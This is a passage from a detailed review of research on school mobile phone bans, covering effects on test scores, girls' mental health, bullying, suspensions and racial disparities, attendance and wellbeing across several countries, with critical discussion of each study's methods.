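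Only 91 schools replied, 21% of those Beland and Murphy approached, and they weren't typical, because their pupils made more progress between 11 and 16 than pupils elsewhere in the same cities. A head who bans phones may also tighten discipline in other ways, so Beland and Murphy asked schools about other changes in policy and leadership and adjusted for them. They also tested a pretend ban, dated two years before the real one, and found no gain, which suggests that the schools weren't already improving. But that test can't rule out the effect of another change made at the same time as the ban.

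In *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools* (2019), Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors partly replicated the English study and got replies from about 75% of schools. They found no effect on students' results and could rule out even small gains. To get so many replies, they asked schools for less information about their bans. In *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024), Abrahamsson points out that they also had only school averages, so they couldn't check whether some groups of students had gained. That limitation doesn't explain why their result differed from the English one, because the English gain was large enough to show up in the average.

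Abrahamsson (2026) studied Norway, where national registers link each student's school to grades, medical visits and later schooling. The Journal of Human Resources published the study in March 2026, but the detailed figures that follow are from the 2024 discussion paper. In 2019 Abrahamsson asked all 1,187 Norwegian middle schools when they had restricted phones, and 45% answered. The analysis covers about 161,000 students who finished middle school, at about 16, between 2010 and 2018.

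Girls who had a ban throughout middle school scored up to 0.22 SD higher in maths exams. Outside examiners grade these exams, so teachers can't have raised the marks because girls behaved better. Girls' overall grades rose by 0.08 SD, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their Norwegian and English exam results didn't improve. Girls were also four to seven percentage points more likely to choose an academic high school course, from a base of 49%. Boys' results did not change significantly. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that bans affected girls' education differently from boys', and Abrahamsson found no effect on overall grades for all students combined. *Mobile Devices and Children's Development* cites an earlier study by Guldvik and Kvinnsland (2018), also on Norwegian schools, that found no academic effect.

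The health results are more striking. Before the bans, girls averaged 3.4 visits to specialists for psychological symptoms during middle school. Three to four years after a ban began, they averaged 2 to 2.7 fewer. Visits to family doctors for such symptoms fell by 0.22, or about 29%. The share of girls receiving any treatment did not change, so the fall came from fewer visits per patient. Girls whose fathers had no academic education accounted for most of the fall, and their overall grades also improved the most. Boys' visits did not change.

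Three to four years after a ban, bullying had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations of school averages among both girls and boys. If a tenth of the variance in survey answers lies between schools, that equals about 0.13 standard deviations of individual students' answers. Abrahamsson also describes the fall as a reduction of more than 40%, but this doesn't mean that 40% fewer students were bullied, because the measure is an average of answers on a five-point scale.

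Only 45% of the schools with a ban collected phones or told students not to bring them. The rest had more lenient rules that let students use phones at breaks. Marginal Revolution's *Did Norwegian schools actually ban cell phones?* (2024) quotes Abrahamsson's separate results for strict and lenient schools. Specialist visits fell by 2.3 per girl under strict rules and by 3.48 under lenient ones. It seems unlikely that silencing phones in lessons would do more for girls' mental health than taking them away all day. The lenient figure also exceeds the 3.4 visits that girls averaged before the bans, so it can be right only if girls at those schools started well above the average. The results for grades are more believable, with girls at strict schools gaining 0.12 standard deviations.

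The estimates also call for caution because Abrahamsson had no group of schools that never adopted a ban. They come partly from comparing new bans with older ones, whose effects may still have been changing. The health findings are a good reason to study the question again, but they are not strong enough to predict how many appointments a ban will prevent at a school.

### Regional bans in Spain and Australia

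When a government imposes a ban, researchers can worry less that the results reflect the kind of head teacher who chooses one. *Banning mobile phones in schools* (Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella, 2022) compares two Spanish regions that banned phones in schools as of 2015 with the rest of the country. It uses difference-in-differences and synthetic control, a related method that combines other regions in whatever proportions best reproduce the banning region's earlier results. The combined results are then used to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

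According to Lichand and colleagues' summary, PISA scores rose by about 0.10 SD. Abrahamsson adds that they rose in only one of the two regions. Bullying fell in both regions. Abrahamsson reports a fall of 15 to 18% among children aged 12 to 14 and 9 to 18% among those aged 15 to 17.

With only two banning regions, anything else that changed there at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the ban. La Voz de Lanzarote's *The ban on cell phones in schools reaches all of Spain* also reports that Castilla y León, one of the comparison regions, has banned phones in classrooms since 2007. It can still serve as a comparison if the effect of its ban is stable, because the subtraction removes a stable effect. But if the ban became more useful as smartphones spread, scores would have risen there too, and the study would understate the gain.

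Australian states introduced phone bans from 2020 onward, at different times. *Smartphones and mental health*, a difference-in-differences study of those bans, reports modest improvements in students' mental health. The result is hard to interpret because the states also had very different pandemic lockdowns over the same period.

### Rio de Janeiro's citywide ban

In August 2023 Rio de Janeiro banned phones during lessons in all its municipal schools, except for teacher-led activities. In February 2024 it extended the ban to the whole school day. This left no school without a ban, so Lichand and colleagues compared schools by how much their rules had changed. Their comparison group was middle schools that had already banned phones all day. The other schools had restricted phones only in lessons or left the decision to each teacher. The researchers classified the schools using a May 2025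 survey of principals, which 90% of middle schools answered.

Schools with strict rules were more often in better-off areas and had higher scores. To make the groups more alike, the researchers matched 77 schools of each kind on location, facilities and students' backgrounds. These schools had about 97,000 students, who took tests every quarter from 2022 to 2024. The gap in scores between the groups had stayed roughly constant before the ban.

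After the whole-day ban began, scores rose by 0.061 SD more in the schools that had lacked strict rules (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.12). That is 2.3 percentile points, or about a fifth of what these students normally gain in a year. The gain was 0.08 SD in maths and 0.045 SD in Portuguese. It grew to nearly 0.1 SD by the end of 2024.

The results by grade and school are consistent with the ban having caused the gain. Students in grades 7 and 8 gained 0.09 to 0.10 SD. Students gained little in grade 6, where fewer had used phones, and in grade 9, where principals found the rule hard to enforce. Scores also rose mainly in schools where principals reported a fall in phone use.

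Other changes in 2024 are the main threat to this result. Rio introduced a harder test in the same quarter as the whole-day ban and hired more teachers for underserved schools in the middle of the year. Because the schools without strict rules were poorer on average, either change could have affected them differently. Adjusting for earlier scores and the number of students per teacher hardly changed the estimate, but it fell to 0.044 SD when the researchers used all 325 middle schools instead of the matched ones.

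From August 2023 until February 2024, Rio banned phones only during lessons. Scores in the matched schools rose by an estimated 0.01 SD only in that period. This is weak evidence that a whole-day ban works better, because students had little time to benefit from the milder rule and some estimates for all schools show a gain of about 0.03 SD.

### How 0.06 became 0.2

The 0.061 SD figure is the difference between two groups of schools that both had the ban, so it leaves out any gains from the ban in the comparison schools. In an April 2026 draft, Lichand and colleagues tried to add those gains back and estimated the ban's full effect at about 0.2 SD.

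They did this through the treatment contrast. Principals had estimated how many students in each grade used phones in class for personal purposes, before the ban and after it. The researchers counted a grade as having heavy use if the answer was "most" or "all". For the matched schools, the calculation looks like this:

| | Schools with strict rules before | Other schools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
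| Grades with heavy phone use before the ban | 39.9% | 56.1% | 16.2 points |
| Fall after the ban | 23.9 points | 34.2 points | 10.3 points |
| Gain in test scores | 0.14 SD (inferred) | 0.20 SD (inferred) | 0.061 SD (estimated) |

Heavy use fell by 10.3 points more in the other schools, and their scores rose by 0.061 SD more. That is about 0.006 SD for each point. If every point is worth the same everywhere, the full fall of 34.2 points is worth 0.20 SD. In general:

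whole effect = difference in gains × (total fall in phone use ÷ extra fall in phone use)

In Rio the multiplier is 34.2 ÷ 10.3, or about 3.3.

The crucial assumption is that students in the strict schools gained 0.14 SD from their own fall in phone use. The test scores cannot confirm this, because Rio had no schools without a ban to compare them with, and the harder test lowered scores everywhere. The whole effect in the other schools would be 0.061 SD if students in the strict schools gained nothing, and could be above 0.2 SD if they gained more from each point of the fall in phone use than students elsewhere.

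The multiplier also depends on how the researchers defined heavy use. If they had counted grades where "some", "most" or "all" students used phones, the fall would have been 30.6 points in the strict schools and 32.9 in the others. With an extra fall of only 2.3 points, the same formula gives a whole effect of about 0.87 SD, more than two and a half years of normal progress. That figure is not credible, because an extra fall of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, and Lichand and colleagues don't propose it. The result becomes unstable when the extra fall, which is the formula's denominator, is small.

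Even the researchers' preferred line implies, oddly, that moving a grade out of the heavy-use category raises its scores by about 0.6 SD, or nearly two years of progress. The categories probably miss much of the change in phone use. In interviews, principals at two strict schools said that most of their older students used phones in class, as did principals at laxer schools. But one of the strict-school principals added that students spent at most 10% of a typical maths class on their phones, while a principal at a school with partial rules said that 30 to 40% of eighth graders were on theirs the whole time. If phone use actually fell twice as far in the other schools as in the strict ones, the multiplier would be 2 and the whole effect about 0.12 SD.

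The 0.20 SD estimate is less certain than the 0.061 SD estimate. The researchers' standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.43, which includes zero, while the interval for 0.061 SD does not. They called the calculation behind the larger estimate illustrative, and the abstract of Lichand and colleagues' later version gives only the 0.06, which is the better figure to quote. The whole effect was probably larger, but how much larger is mostly guesswork.

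The same formula applies to any study whose comparison schools also restrict phones. For the American schools that used phone pouches, the multiplier is about 2, but Allcott and colleagues found an average effect near zero, so doubling it still gives a very small effect.

### Rules in individual classrooms

In Chile, teachers often decided for themselves whether students could use phones, so one student might face different rules in maths and in reading. *The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms* (Shi and Villarroel, 2026) follows teachers who changed their rules between surveys, and compares the same student's results in subjects with different rules. The data cover about 173,000 eighth graders in 2017 and 2019 and 187,000 tenth graders in 2017 and 2018.

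Restrictions reduced the share of eighth graders who used phones in class for entertainment by three percentage points from about 30%, so roughly one in ten of those students stopped. Tenth graders didn't change their behaviour. Test scores did not rise in either grade, and eighth graders became about 3% less likely to say they felt capable in the subject. Shi and Villarroel have no evidence that these students had become less capable.

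This finding reflects weak rules rather than the effect of phones. Even if giving up a phone raised a student's score by 0.5 SD, a very large effect, a three-point fall in use would raise the average by only 0.015 SD. Nearly all the teachers already restricted phones to some degree (94% in grade 8 allowed them never or only a few times), and only 10 to 15% changed their answer between surveys. The question about phone use also covered all of a student's classes, so it may miss a larger change in one of them.

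The Indian trial by Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) tested a much firmer rule, under which students had to hand in their phones in class. The trial involved nearly 17,000 college students. The rule raised grades by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, or about three percentile points, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). Lower-performing students, first-years and those outside science and technology subjects gained most. Students who experienced the rule also became more supportive of restrictions.

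Because the researchers assigned the rule at random, they did not have to assume parallel trends, and differences between people who choose bans and people who don't can't explain the result. The study is therefore the best evidence that taking phones away during class can improve academic results. It is weaker evidence of how much a school would gain. College students are mostly adults, and lecturers seldom supervise them as closely as schoolteachers supervise children. Schools that start collecting phones have usually already told students to keep them out of sight, so the rule changes less. College grades may also respond differently from standardised tests, for example if the grades reward attendance or coursework.

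Younger students might instead benefit more when someone else removes the temptation, because they may have less self-control. First-years, who are closest to school age, gained more, which fits this idea, but they may just have been less used to studying on their own.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies cover different periods, and few of them measured what happened to phone use:

| Place | Results from | Fall in phone use | Effect on scores or grades | Who gained most |
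|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2001–2011 | No data | 0.06 to 0.07 SD | Low achievers |
| Sweden | 1997–2017 | No data | None | School averages only |
| Norway | 2010–2018 | No data | None in overall grades; 0.08 SD for girls | Girls from less educated families |
| Spain | Before and after 2015 | No data | About 0.10 SD, in one region | Regional averages only |
| Rio de Janeiro | 2022–2024 | 34 points in heavy use, 10 more than in comparison schools | 0.06 SD | Low achievers; grades 7 and 8 |
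| Chile | 2017–2019 | 3 points in grade 8, none in grade 10 | None | No group |
| India (colleges) | Trial reported in 2025 | Phones collected in class | 0.086 SD | Low achievers and first-years |

The English estimate is several times larger than those from the recent American pouch studies, although changes in phones would predict the opposite. English pupils in the 2000s mostly had phones for calls and texts. If bans work by removing distraction, they should help more now that phones offer videos, games and social media. The English estimate may have been too high, since it came from a small and unusual group of schools. Bans may also have become less effective because students now have other screens to turn to.

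The Swedish researchers suggested something similar. *Mobile ban in Swedish schools is not effective* (2019), a summary from their research institute, IFN, reports that Swedish schools had long invested in laptops and tablets and used them in everyday lessons, and that teachers let students use phones for some schoolwork. A ban there might remove a useful tool while leaving many other ways to be distracted. The researchers also thought that many teachers had restricted phones in their own classrooms before their schools formally banned them. If so, the formal bans would have changed little, and the study would mostly have measured the effect of making existing restrictions official. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody can tell which matters more without records of phone or laptop use.

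Differences in how far phone use fell explain some of the results. Chilean restrictions barely changed behaviour and had no effect on scores, while Rio's ban changed behaviour substantially and scores rose. Within England, scores rose only where heads said pupils complied. But lockable pouches greatly reduced phone use in American schools and scores hardly moved, so other factors must matter too. Lichand and colleagues suggest that school facilities, enforcement and earlier habits of phone use may matter differently in a middle-income country. In the matched Rio schools without strict rules, principals had reported heavy phone use in more than half of all grades, which left a lot of room for improvement.

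Low achievers gained most from phone bans in England, Rio and India, three very different settings. This is the most consistent pattern in the international evidence, though the Rio estimates for separate groups of students are imprecise. A possible explanation is that only stronger students can ignore a phone. In the Harvard-led study in the United States, however, students who started the year behind gained no more than others. An English or Brazilian school with many struggling students therefore has some reason to expect more than the average gain, but an American school has less reason to.

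The evidence on girls and boys is much less consistent. In Norway, only girls gained. Abrahamsson suggests this is because girls used their phones more, with 60% spending at least two hours a day on social media, compared with 32% of boys. But Beland and Murphy found very similar results for both sexes in England, and in Florida the gain was statistically significant only for boys. Chance may explain some of these differences.

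Some of the disagreement may come from faulty memories. The English, Swedish and Norwegian studies rely on school leaders to report when bans began. In England, heads in 2013 had to recall rules going back to 2000, and many would not have been at the school that long. Suppose a ban began in 2008 and raised scores by 0.06 SD, but the head reports that it began in 2006. Researchers with results up to 2010 would then count five years of the ban instead of three and find an average gain of only 0.036 SD. Random mistakes like this make a real effect look smaller, which could have contributed to Sweden's null result.

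Faulty memories can also exaggerate the effect. A head who is proud of turning a school around may date the phone ban to the year results began to improve. The later success may also lead the head to recall that pupils obeyed the ban. Beland and Murphy acknowledged this risk but expected heads to know their schools' policies well, and they checked other changes of policy and leadership on schools' websites. The Norwegian principals had an easier task because new bans there peaked in 2016, only three years before the survey.

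The bans in Spain and Rio have official dates, so the results there don't depend on anyone remembering when the rule began. But in Rio, principals had to recall in 2025 how strict their schools had been before the citywide ban. If some principals of lax schools described them as strict, the two groups were more alike than the researchers thought, and the true difference in gains was probably larger than 0.06 SD.

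## What happens to discipline, attendance and bullying?

In the United States, suspensions rose in the first year of phone bans and then mostly fell back. The Florida district that Figlio and Özek studied has the most detailed record, because it includes the date of every incident.

### Suspensions in Florida

The district began punishing students for using phones in September 2023, about a month after its ban took effect. Figlio and Özek found that the suspension rate more than doubled from the month before punishments began to the month after. Some of that increase was seasonal. The rate was only 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier, an increase of about 50 students per 10,000. If the suspension rate in the first month of school was similar in both years, suspensions must also have risen by about 60% at the same point in the year before the ban.

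Suspensions stayed high for the rest of the year. To estimate how much of this was due to the ban, the researchers again compared schools with heavy and light phone use. Trends were similar in the two groups until punishments began, after which suspensions rose by an extra 12% in the schools with heavy phone use. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, so this result narrowly misses statistical significance. In-school suspensions, which keep students in a supervised room instead of in lessons, rose by nearly 20%, which is statistically significant.

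As with the test scores, these figures could be too low because the comparison schools also had the ban. The figures are also less precise than they look.

It is less clear how far suspensions fell in the second year. Figlio and Özek write in one place that the district's rate returned to its level before the ban, and in another that it remained somewhat higher. Their comparison of schools shows no overall effect by then, but that average conceals opposite results for younger and older students. In middle and high schools, the ban's estimated effect on the number of students suspended each month, per 10,000, was:

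| Type of suspension | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Any | +34 (16%) | +20 (9%, not significant) |
| In-school | +24 (15%) | +7 (4%, not significant) |
| Out-of-school | +17 (16%) | +18 (17%) |

Out-of-school suspensions were as far above normal in the second year as in the first. Figlio and Özek write in their article for general readers that disciplinary rates returned to pre-ban levels, which is too optimistic about out-of-school suspensions.

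In elementary schools, by contrast, the second-year estimate is a fall in suspensions of 32 per 10,000, more than half the comparison schools' average. A phone ban is unlikely to have caused this, since phone activity in elementary schools was already low and fell by only a third. Something else probably reduced suspensions there, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimates for older students too.

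### Suspensions at schools with pouches

Suspensions also rose at schools that adopted lockable pouches, by about 16% in the first year. Allcott and colleagues estimated this from discipline records in 22 states, comparing schools within each state as they had for test scores. They converted the result to a percentage using the spread of suspension rates in California. By that conversion, the share of students suspended in a year rose from about 3% to 3.5%, or five more students in a school of 1,000.

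The percentage is close to Florida's, but the Florida district suspended students far more often to begin with. Its 12% rise amounts to about 13 extra suspensions per 1,000 students over the eight months of enforcement, counting a student once for each month in which they were suspended.

At the pouch schools, the effect moved towards zero in the second year and was slightly negative in the third. Zaske (2026) describes this as a return to previous levels in a Stanford University summary, *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*. That is the most likely reading, but the later estimates are imprecise, and the third-year estimate again comes only from the earliest adopters. The average over all the years studied is still a rise of about 11%.

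A fall in suspensions could mean students got used to the rule or staff stopped enforcing it. In Florida, phone activity was still far below its old level in the autumn of the second year, so students were probably complying. The same is likely at the pouch schools, where phone activity did not rebound either.

### Who gets suspended

In the first year of Florida's ban, in-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%, while the changes for white and Hispanic students were not statistically significant. The increase was 48 suspensions per 10,000 Black students each month, or about four per 100 over the eight months of enforcement. Even in the comparison schools, Black students received in-school suspensions at 2.6 times the rate of white students.

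A higher starting rate does not explain the whole difference. If suspensions of white students had also risen by 30%, the increase would have been about 18 per 10,000. The estimated increase was 5, and the upper end of its confidence interval is about 17. The results for Hispanic students are much less clear, as they are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 30%.

Figlio told Chalkbeat that Black students seemed to be getting fewer of the ban's benefits and "more of the disciplinary costs". The evidence is stronger for the claim about discipline than for the claim about benefits. In the first year, white students' test scores rose by one percentile point and Black students' scores did not improve. But on the spring test in the second year, the gains were practically the same, at 1.4 points for white students and 1.2 for Black students.

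The pouch study used each school's overall discipline rate, so it can't show whether this pattern is national. In Florida, suspensions also rose more for boys than for girls, whose increase was not statistically significant.

### Why did suspensions rise?

The simplest explanation is that schools were suspending students for using phones. Florida's first month under the ban, when staff could not yet punish students for breaking it, supports this. Students were already using their phones much less, but suspensions did not rise faster in the schools with heavy phone use until punishments were allowed. If students had responded to losing their phones by fighting or disrupting lessons, some of that should have shown up in the first month. However, one month at the start of a school year is a short test, and students might take longer to get bored or start quarrelling.

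Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026) draws on interviews and focus groups with 61 people aged 14 to 22. A 16-year-old said his school gave an in-school suspension to anyone who had a phone out, and that on some days the suspension room was too full to take anyone else. He also said students broke open their phone pouches and repaired them before staff checked. These accounts come from a small group, so they don't show how common such practices are.

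Students may also have misbehaved in other ways. Allcott and colleagues point out that students without phones spend more time with each other, which can lead to both friendships and arguments. This could help explain why suspensions rose at pouch schools even though locked phones are harder to misuse. It would also fit the continued rise in out-of-school suspensions among older students in Florida, if schools reserve that penalty for more serious offences.

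By contrast, a former assistant principal at Dothan, the Alabama middle school with the lockbox, reported improvements. Longshore told Chalkbeat that there were far fewer fights and less drama after the ban, though the lunchroom got louder. This is plausible, since students there had used their phones to advertise fights, but Longshore is not a neutral judge, having introduced the ban as an administrator.

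Records of the reason for each suspension would help to separate these explanations. If schools were only punishing phone use, suspensions for phones should rise while those for fighting stay the same. Neither study breaks suspensions down this way. Even detailed records could mislead, since a school may record a student's refusal to hand over a phone as "defiance", which would look like a different kind of misbehaviour.

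A no-show rule leaves much to each teacher's judgement, so unequal enforcement may explain why the rise was concentrated among Black students. The Center for Digital Thriving cites earlier research that found racial bias in school discipline, which makes this explanation plausible. Figlio told Chalkbeat that the Florida study could not determine why Black students received more suspensions.

The result has at least two other possible explanations. Black students may have broken the rule more often, or they may have been more likely to attend schools that punished every offender harshly. The study compared Black students at schools with heavy phone use with those at schools with light use. A few very strict schools with many Black students could therefore have produced the result even if each school treated all its students alike.

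Comparing Black and white students within the same school would test the idea about strict schools. To find out whether staff punish the same behaviour differently, researchers would also need to know who used a phone, not just who got caught. Observers could count phones in a sample of lessons and compare the counts with the school's punishments. Schools that check every student's pouch at the door offer another test. If racial gaps were much smaller for violations found at the door than for those reported from classrooms, teachers' discretion would be the likely cause.

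### Can schools avoid the rise?

New York State ruled out suspensions for phone use in a law that the governor signed on May 9, 2025, according to *No Cell from Bell to Bell* (Rifkin, 2025). But under NYC Public Schools' *Cell Phone and Electronic Device Policy*, a student who repeatedly refuses to hand over or store a device may still be suspended. Otherwise schools can confiscate the device, meet with parents or, if the behaviour is disruptive enough, remove the student from the classroom. A student who is removed also misses lessons, though the removal may not count as a suspension in the statistics.

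There are no results yet on whether New York's approach works. The pouch study's discipline data end in spring 2025, before the state's restrictions began that September. Students may also obey a rule less if they know they can't be suspended for breaking it.

Instead of suspending students who broke the phone ban, Dothan held their phones until a parent collected them. Discipline improved overall, according to Longshore. The number of students he referred to summer school fell from about 80 before the ban to 20 in the summer of 2025, although state test scores hardly changed. The ban and the penalty began at the same time, so there is no way to tell which of them helped, or whether something else did.

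Suspensions in Florida rose as soon as the grace period ended. A grace period may still help students learn the rule, but a school that plans to suspend students afterwards should expect more suspensions.

New York also requires reports that analyse demographic disparities in enforcement, according to the law's text in FindLaw's *Use of internet-enabled devices during the school day*. If a disparity is statistically significant, the report must include a plan to reduce it.

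Whether a disparity meets that threshold depends heavily on the number of students. Suppose a small district punishes 12 of its 100 Black students and six of its 100 white students. The rate for Black students is twice as high, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the district would not need a plan. A district with ten times as many students and the same rates would need one. Small districts could therefore have serious disparities for years without having to act, unless someone combined their figures over several years or across districts.

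Prinstein and Evans recommend that every state require annual public reports of punishments under its phone policy, broken down by race, gender and disability. They also advise state agencies to prepare schools for enforcement problems in the first year, and advise schools to train staff to enforce the rule consistently. These are sensible precautions, but researchers have not tested whether they reduce suspensions or racial gaps.

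### Attendance

After the ban in Florida, unexcused absences (excluding suspensions) fell by about 0.5 percentage points in both years in schools with heavy phone use, relative to the comparison schools. That is a little less than one day per student in a 180-day school year. In middle and high schools they fell by about 0.7 points, or 1.3 days per student in the first year and 1.2 in the second. There was no clear change in elementary schools.

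Total absences did not fall when Figlio and Özek analysed all students together. This could mean that excused absences rose, perhaps because more parents called in to explain them. But in separate analyses by school level, total absences fell in the first year by 0.49 points in elementary schools and 0.65 points in middle and high schools, though only the second fall was statistically significant. The figure for all students would normally lie between those two, so it is odd that it is almost exactly zero.

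The mix of schools may explain this. The group with heavy phone use had more middle schools, so if attendance was falling among older students across the district, the decline could have hidden an improvement. The separate figures are therefore more informative, and they suggest that older students came to school slightly more often, at least in the first year.

Better attendance could also have raised test scores. In an exploratory analysis, Figlio and Özek found that the fall in unexcused absences could account for nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools. They caution that the fall in absences may also reflect other improvements in school life that they did not measure.

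A rough calculation suggests that the extra days alone can't have had such a large effect. Middle and high school scores rose by 0.9 of a percentile point in the second year, so half the gain is about 0.45 of a point, or 0.012 SD. At the rate of learning that the Harvard-led team assumed for eighth graders, that is about seven school days' progress, but students attended just over one extra day. More likely, students who felt better about school both attended more and worked harder. If so, getting absent students back into class by other means would not necessarily produce the same gain.

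The national study found no improvement in attendance. In the first year with pouches, attendance fell by about 0.2 percentage points, or a third of a day per student, and then returned to normal. Allcott and colleagues can rule out an average rise of more than 0.056 percentage points over the years studied, or about a tenth of a day per year. Chronic absenteeism, which most states define as missing at least 10% of school days, did not change either.

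Extra suspensions probably did not hide an improvement in attendance. States usually count an out-of-school suspension as an absence, so a rise in suspensions could cancel out better attendance. But California records the reasons for absences, and the researchers found no effect there even after excluding absences due to discipline.

The two studies used different measures, and unexcused absences could have fallen at pouch schools while excused absences rose. But if excused absences had stayed the same, a fall like the one in Florida would have raised attendance by about nine times the largest increase consistent with the national results. A school adopting pouches therefore has little reason to expect better attendance. The Florida result may still be real for that district, where the rule and its enforcement differed.

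### Online bullying

Nearly half of Americans aged 13 to 17 have experienced cyberbullying, according to a survey that Figlio and Özek cite. Lockable pouches did not change how likely students thought they were to be bullied online by someone from their school.

Allcott and colleagues took this result from student surveys that schools run through Panorama Education, an education technology company. They found no significant change in any of the three years after schools adopted pouches. The average change was about 0.01 standard deviations of students' answers, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 0.07 in either direction. The Norwegian study found a fall in bullying nearly twice as large as that limit, and the Spanish study also found a fall, but both measured bullying more broadly.

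The most likely reason for the American result is that much online bullying happens outside school, when students have their phones back. A seven-hour school day, 180 days a year, covers only about a fifth of a student's waking hours. A student who gets angry at lunch can wait until the evening to post about it. School laptops may also let students send messages during the day.

Brian Jacob, who co-wrote the pouch study, was still surprised that students' answers about online bullying did not improve. In the Ford School of Public Policy's account of the study, he said many teachers and students had told the researchers that phone use at school was largely responsible for online bullying. They could have been right that many conflicts start at school, since students can film a classmate there and share the video later. But a pouch should prevent most filming, so if filming at school were the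 main cause, the answers should have improved.

The survey question can't settle this because it is about the risk of bullying, not what has happened to the student. A student who was bullied two years ago may still feel at risk after the bullying has stopped. Schools also choose whether to run the survey, so those with results may not be typical. And the question covers only online bullying, so it would miss any change in face-to-face bullying. For example, fewer students might be mocked at lunch because nobody can film them, or more might be because bored students pick on each other.

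## Do phone bans improve wellbeing?

Many people expect phone bans to relieve anxiety and depression. Parents and students in the Gallup survey by Allcott and colleagues expected lockable pouches to help mental health more than test scores or friendships. On the scale from −1 to 1, parents averaged 0.60 for mental health and students 0.22. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that access to phones at school weakens students' relationships and contributes to the rise in anxiety and depression.

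A phone ban could improve wellbeing in two ways. It could reduce the total time students spend on their phones. This helps only if they use them less at school, don't make up the time in the evening, and feel better as a result. A ban could also improve the school day itself, if students who would have scrolled through lunch talk to each other and make friends. This second effect depends much less on evening phone use.

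### Phone time and wellbeing in English schools

SMART Schools, the English project that also estimated staff time, tested most of these steps. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 schools that did not allow recreational phone use during the day with 10 that did, surveying 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 between November 2022 and November 2023.

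The main outcome was the pupils' score on the Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale, a questionnaire scored from 14 to 70 whose items are all positive statements about how people feel and how well they function. Pupils answered it twice, four to eight weeks apart, and the researchers averaged the two scores so that one bad week would matter less.

Pupils used their phones less at schools with restrictive rules. The median pupil there reported 10 minutes of phone use during the school day, compared with an hour at the permissive schools. The average gap, adjusted for differences between the pupils and schools, was 40 minutes, including 32 minutes of social media. This gap may be an overestimate, since pupils who break a rule have a reason to underreport their use.

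Total weekday phone time was practically the same in both groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 29 minutes less to 32 minutes more in the restrictive schools. Wellbeing did not differ clearly either. After adjustment, pupils at restrictive schools scored 0.5 points lower, with an interval from 2.1 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The researchers also found no significant difference in anxiety, depression, classroom behaviour, or sleep measured with wrist-worn motion sensors.

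Goodyear and colleagues designed the study to detect a three-point difference in wellbeing, which they took as the smallest that would matter to a pupil. The interval rules out a gain that large, but a smaller gain of up to about 0.12 standard deviations (SD) remains possible.

A three-point gain was probably unrealistic. Across all 30 schools, each extra hour of weekday phone use was associated with a wellbeing score about 0.5 points lower. Even if phone use caused this whole difference and pupils did not make up for lost phone time at school by using their phones more outside it, 40 minutes less use a day would raise wellbeing by only about 0.36 points, or 0.04 SD, far too little for a study of this size to detect. A three-point gain would require nearly six hours less use a day, but the median pupil's total was only four to six hours.

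Most phone use happens outside school, so a school rule can remove only a small part of it. Supporters of bans drew a similar conclusion. *Yes, phone bans in schools help when done right*, a reply to news coverage of the study, stresses that pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse mental health. It also quotes Goodyear telling the BBC that the findings don't mean bans are wrong, but that more has to be done about phone use outside school. The same team published a qualitative case study in 2026. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *School phone bans or not* says pupils' digital lives affect the school day under either policy.

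### Why one comparison can't settle the cause

*School bans alone not enough to tackle negative impacts*, the University of Birmingham's press release for the 2025 study, says restrictive policies "don't lead to" lower phone use overall or better outcomes. The study can't support this causal claim because the researchers compared the schools during a single year and had no measurements from before the bans.

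If a school bans phones because its pupils are unusually anxious, the ban may help them but only bring them level with pupils elsewhere, so a survey taken afterwards would find no difference. This could easily have happened in some of the schools, because most of the restrictive policies were only one or two years old.

The permissive schools were also unusual. Goodyear and colleagues found 96 among the 1,341 state schools they could have recruited, and 10 of those took part. Three of the 10 selected pupils by ability, compared with one of the 20 restrictive schools. Before adjustment, pupils at restrictive schools scored 1.6 points lower on wellbeing. Adjusting for pupils' sex and ethnicity and for the schools' characteristics removed more than two thirds of that gap. Differences the researchers didn't measure could have shifted the result in either direction.

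Weekend phone use gives reason to doubt that pupils simply made up for lost phone time. On weekend days, when no school rule applied, pupils at restrictive schools reported about 35 minutes more phone use than pupils at other schools, though this difference could be due to chance. If they were heavier phone users in general, we would expect them to use their phones more on weekdays too, but they didn't. The ban may therefore have cut their phone use by about half an hour per weekday, or they may have been catching up at the weekend. Only measurements from before and after a ban could separate these explanations. Goodyear and colleagues still found no significant differences in outcomes after adjusting for weekend phone use.

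The link between phone time and poor mental health has a similar problem, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, a commentary published alongside the study, wrote that there was "little causal evidence to date" that spending less time on social media improves mental health. The causal evidence that does exist is mainly about adults and college students. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher, and a study that found mental health worsened as Facebook spread across American colleges. However, they note that the randomised trial in Indian colleges produced no significant change in overall wellbeing.

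SMART Schools also compared policies that differed little. Nine of the 10 permissive schools allowed phones only at certain times, such as lunch and breaks, or in certain areas, and 16 of the 20 restrictive schools let pupils keep switched-off phones in their bags. The study therefore mostly compared keeping phones out of sight all day with banning them only during lessons. Only four schools put phones out of pupils' reach. They didn't do noticeably better, but four schools are too few to show much.

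### Wellbeing after schools adopted pouches

The American pouch study has the before-and-after data that SMART Schools lacks. It measures wellbeing using the Panorama student surveys, which also covered online bullying. Students said how often in the past week they had felt excited, happy, hopeful, loved and safe, and how often they had felt angry, frustrated, lonely, mad, sad and worried. Allcott and colleagues combined the answers into one index and compared schools that adopted pouches with similar schools that didn't.

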